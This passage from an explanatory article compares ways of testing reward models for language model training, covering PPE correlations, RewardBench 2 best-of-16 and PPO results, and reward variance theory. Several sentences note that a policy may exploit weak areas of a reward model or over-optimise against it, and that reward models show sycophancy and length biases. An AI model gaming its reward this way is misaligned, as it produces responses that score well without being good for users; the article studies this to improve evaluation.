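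Frick and colleagues report an overall correlation of 0.77 between PPE scores and the policies' results. The best predictor was accuracy on individual human votes, ahead of accuracy on checkable answers. How well a reward model ranked whole chat models had almost no relation to the results. Scores in a reward model's weakest categories predicted the results better than its average score did, with a correlation of up to 0.80, perhaps because a policy can exploit any area where the reward model is weak.

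The figure of 0.77 is uncertain because it comes from only nine policies. The usual 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also compared many measures on the same nine policies, which tends to make the best ones look better than they are. A stronger test would choose the measure using one group of reward models and check it on another.

Chatbot Arena supplied both the test votes and the final votes, so part of the correlation only reflects agreement among Arena's voters. When Frick and colleagues corrected the final votes for style, the correlations with human votes fell slightly, but the correlations with checkable answers didn't change.

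DPO also made the reward models' task easier, because they scored only responses from the starting policy. Frick and colleagues warn that other training methods may need different qualities in a reward model.

### RewardBench 2: picking responses

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) compared the two uses of a reward model, picking responses and training a policy. Its new test has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them from previously unpublished chatbot conversations. Most tasks have one correct response and three wrong ones, so random guessing scores 25% on them.

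The test covers factual accuracy, maths, safety, staying on topic and following precise instructions, such as to answer without the letter "u". A sixth category has questions with several right answers. For a prompt to name a colour of the rainbow, for example, a reward model should score "red" and "green" about equally, and both well above a wrong answer.

Reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original. Scores on the two tests matched less closely for other developers' reward models than for those Malik and colleagues had trained, which suggests that some developers may have tuned theirs to the original. RewardBench 2 still uses some machine labels. For the 475 factual prompts, Malik and colleagues had two language models decide which responses were accurate and kept only those on which both agreed.

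RewardBench 2 tested how well 113 reward models pick responses. Each model chose one of 16 responses to every prompt from seven benchmarks, most of which have checkable answers. Across the models, the average benchmark score of the chosen responses had a correlation of 0.87 with the RewardBench 2 score. Liu and colleagues had found a similar relationship for RM-Bench, using one chat model's answers to maths and programming problems.

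This is good evidence that a pair test, or a test with four options, can identify good reward models for best-of-n sampling. But the 113 reward models aren't fully independent, since many share a base model or training data. Malik and colleagues also used a fairly weak chat model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, to write the responses. Stronger models got so many answers right that choosing among their responses mattered less, so the correlation could be lower for current assistants.

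### RewardBench 2: training a policy

Malik and colleagues then trained the same Tulu model with PPO against 17 reward models and measured its average score on nine benchmarks. It started at 54.1. (The PPO and best-of-16 averages cover different benchmarks and shouldn't be compared with each other.)

| Group of reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
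| Built on Tulu, matching training prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Built on Tulu, different training prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Built on Tulu, deliberately bad | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

For the nine reward models in the first row, the test score barely predicted the policy score. One that scored 49.8 on RewardBench 2 led to a policy score of 60.2, while one that scored 68.7 led to 59.8. The three built on Llama had the highest test scores and were the best at picking responses, but PPO with them improved the policy by at most 2.3 points.

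These results also show how much a correlation depends on which reward models a study includes. Across all 17 reward models, the correlation between the RewardBench 2 score and the PPO result is about 0.72. Malik and colleagues made three of these models deliberately bad by training them on preference data with flipped labels, and without those three the correlation is about −0.72. A test that seems to predict training results may therefore only distinguish terrible reward models from the rest.

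Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model for PPO should come from the same line of models as the policy. By this they mean more than a shared base model, because Tulu and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct have the same base and their different fine-tuning was enough to affect the results. The gap remained in repeat runs with a lower KL penalty, and scores on RewardBench, RM-Bench and PPE were just as misleading.

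The paper doesn't establish why the match matters. It finds that reward models slightly favour responses from the model they were built on, but it isn't clear how this would harm training.

This kind of mismatch can't explain the HelpSteer3 results. The English and multilingual reward models were both built on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, the same model as the policy. The 2024 reward model was built on the older Llama 3.1, yet the policy trained with it scored better than the policy trained with the multilingual reward model.

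Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model and apply it to their own model, instead of downloading the finished reward model. The evidence comes from models with about 8 billion parameters, and most of the benchmarks have checkable answers, so the advice may not hold for larger assistants or for open-ended writing.

### Reward variance

Accuracy depends only on which response gets the higher score, whereas a policy also learns from how far apart the scores are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies this through reward variance, a measure of how widely rewards spread across the responses a policy is likely to write to one prompt.

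Suppose a policy is equally likely to write four responses, and their true quality rises from A to D. Two reward models score them as follows:

| | A | B | C | D | Pairs in the right order | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model 1 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 100% | 0.0005 |
| Reward model 2 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 83% | 0.13 |

The average reward, which is roughly the baseline in REINFORCE, is 0.50 for both reward models. Response D scores 0.03 above it with the first reward model and 0.50 above it with the second. Training with the second therefore increases the probability of the best response much faster, even though that model ranks B and C in the wrong order.

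Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

variance^(−1/3)

The second variance is 260 times the first, so this minimum time is about 6.4 times as long with the perfectly accurate reward model. The actual difference could be larger, because the formula gives only a lower limit.

They also prove, in a simplified setting, that a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy arbitrarily more slowly than one that gets nearly every pair wrong. For example, a reward model could score the best of 1,000 responses far above the rest and put the other 999 in reverse order. It would rank only 0.2% of pairs correctly but still direct the policy to the best response.

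A developer could fix the first reward model in the table by multiplying its scores by 16, which would raise the variance 256-fold. Developers often rescale rewards for this reason. Rescaling helps less if the reward model's scores vary widely across some responses but not across the ones the policy writes.

This is also why the best reward model depends on the policy. Suppose a reward model gives −1 to nonsense and about 0.5 to anything fluent. A weak policy that writes nonsense half the time gets rewards with a variance of about 0.56, and quickly learns to stop. A strong policy never writes nonsense, so all its responses get about the same reward and it learns almost nothing. The reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of pairs is the same for both policies.

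Experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters supported the theory. In some cases, training on a higher-variance proxy raised a policy's true reward faster than training on the true reward. However, the theory is about how fast reward rises, and a fast early rise doesn't guarantee a good result. If a reward model has high variance and low accuracy, the policy may learn to exploit it sooner.

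Low variance in reward scores might have contributed to the HelpSteer3 results. Annotators for the multilingual data expressed weaker preferences than the other annotators, so the multilingual reward model may have learned to give its policy's responses more similar scores. The policy would then have improved more slowly during a short run. This is a guess, and checking it would require the rewards from the training runs.

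### What a better test would contain

A better test would sample many responses to each prompt from the policy the developer plans to train. PPE comes close, with 32 responses from one model. Frick and colleagues argue that picking the best of 32 moves a policy about as far as PPO does, but the KL divergence from the original policy is only about 2.5 nats, and reinforcement learning can move it much further. The test should therefore also include responses from policies late in training, where over-optimisation is most likely.

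The labels should separate correctness from popularity. Known answers or expert checks can provide the first, and human votes the second.

The results should also include more than a single accuracy figure. They should report the reward variance for that policy, the score in the weakest category, and how the quality of the chosen response changes as the number of samples grows. On PPE's programming problems, many reward models began to choose worse code as the number of responses increased, which an average over pairs would not show.

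The test should also check for particular biases. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B had the top score on RewardBench 2, 84.1%, but Fein and colleagues found biases involving length, confidence and sycophancy in it and four other reward models. The order of the answer options also affected the scores.

Finally, to show that the test predicts the results of training, researchers would need to train policies on the same prompts for the same number of steps, changing only the reward model, and repeat this with several starting policies. Nine policies are too few, because if the true correlation is about 0.77, measuring it to within 0.1 would take roughly 65 separately trained policies, each with its own human evaluation. Most developers can't afford that, but they can run a short trial with each of a few promising reward models and have people check the responses.
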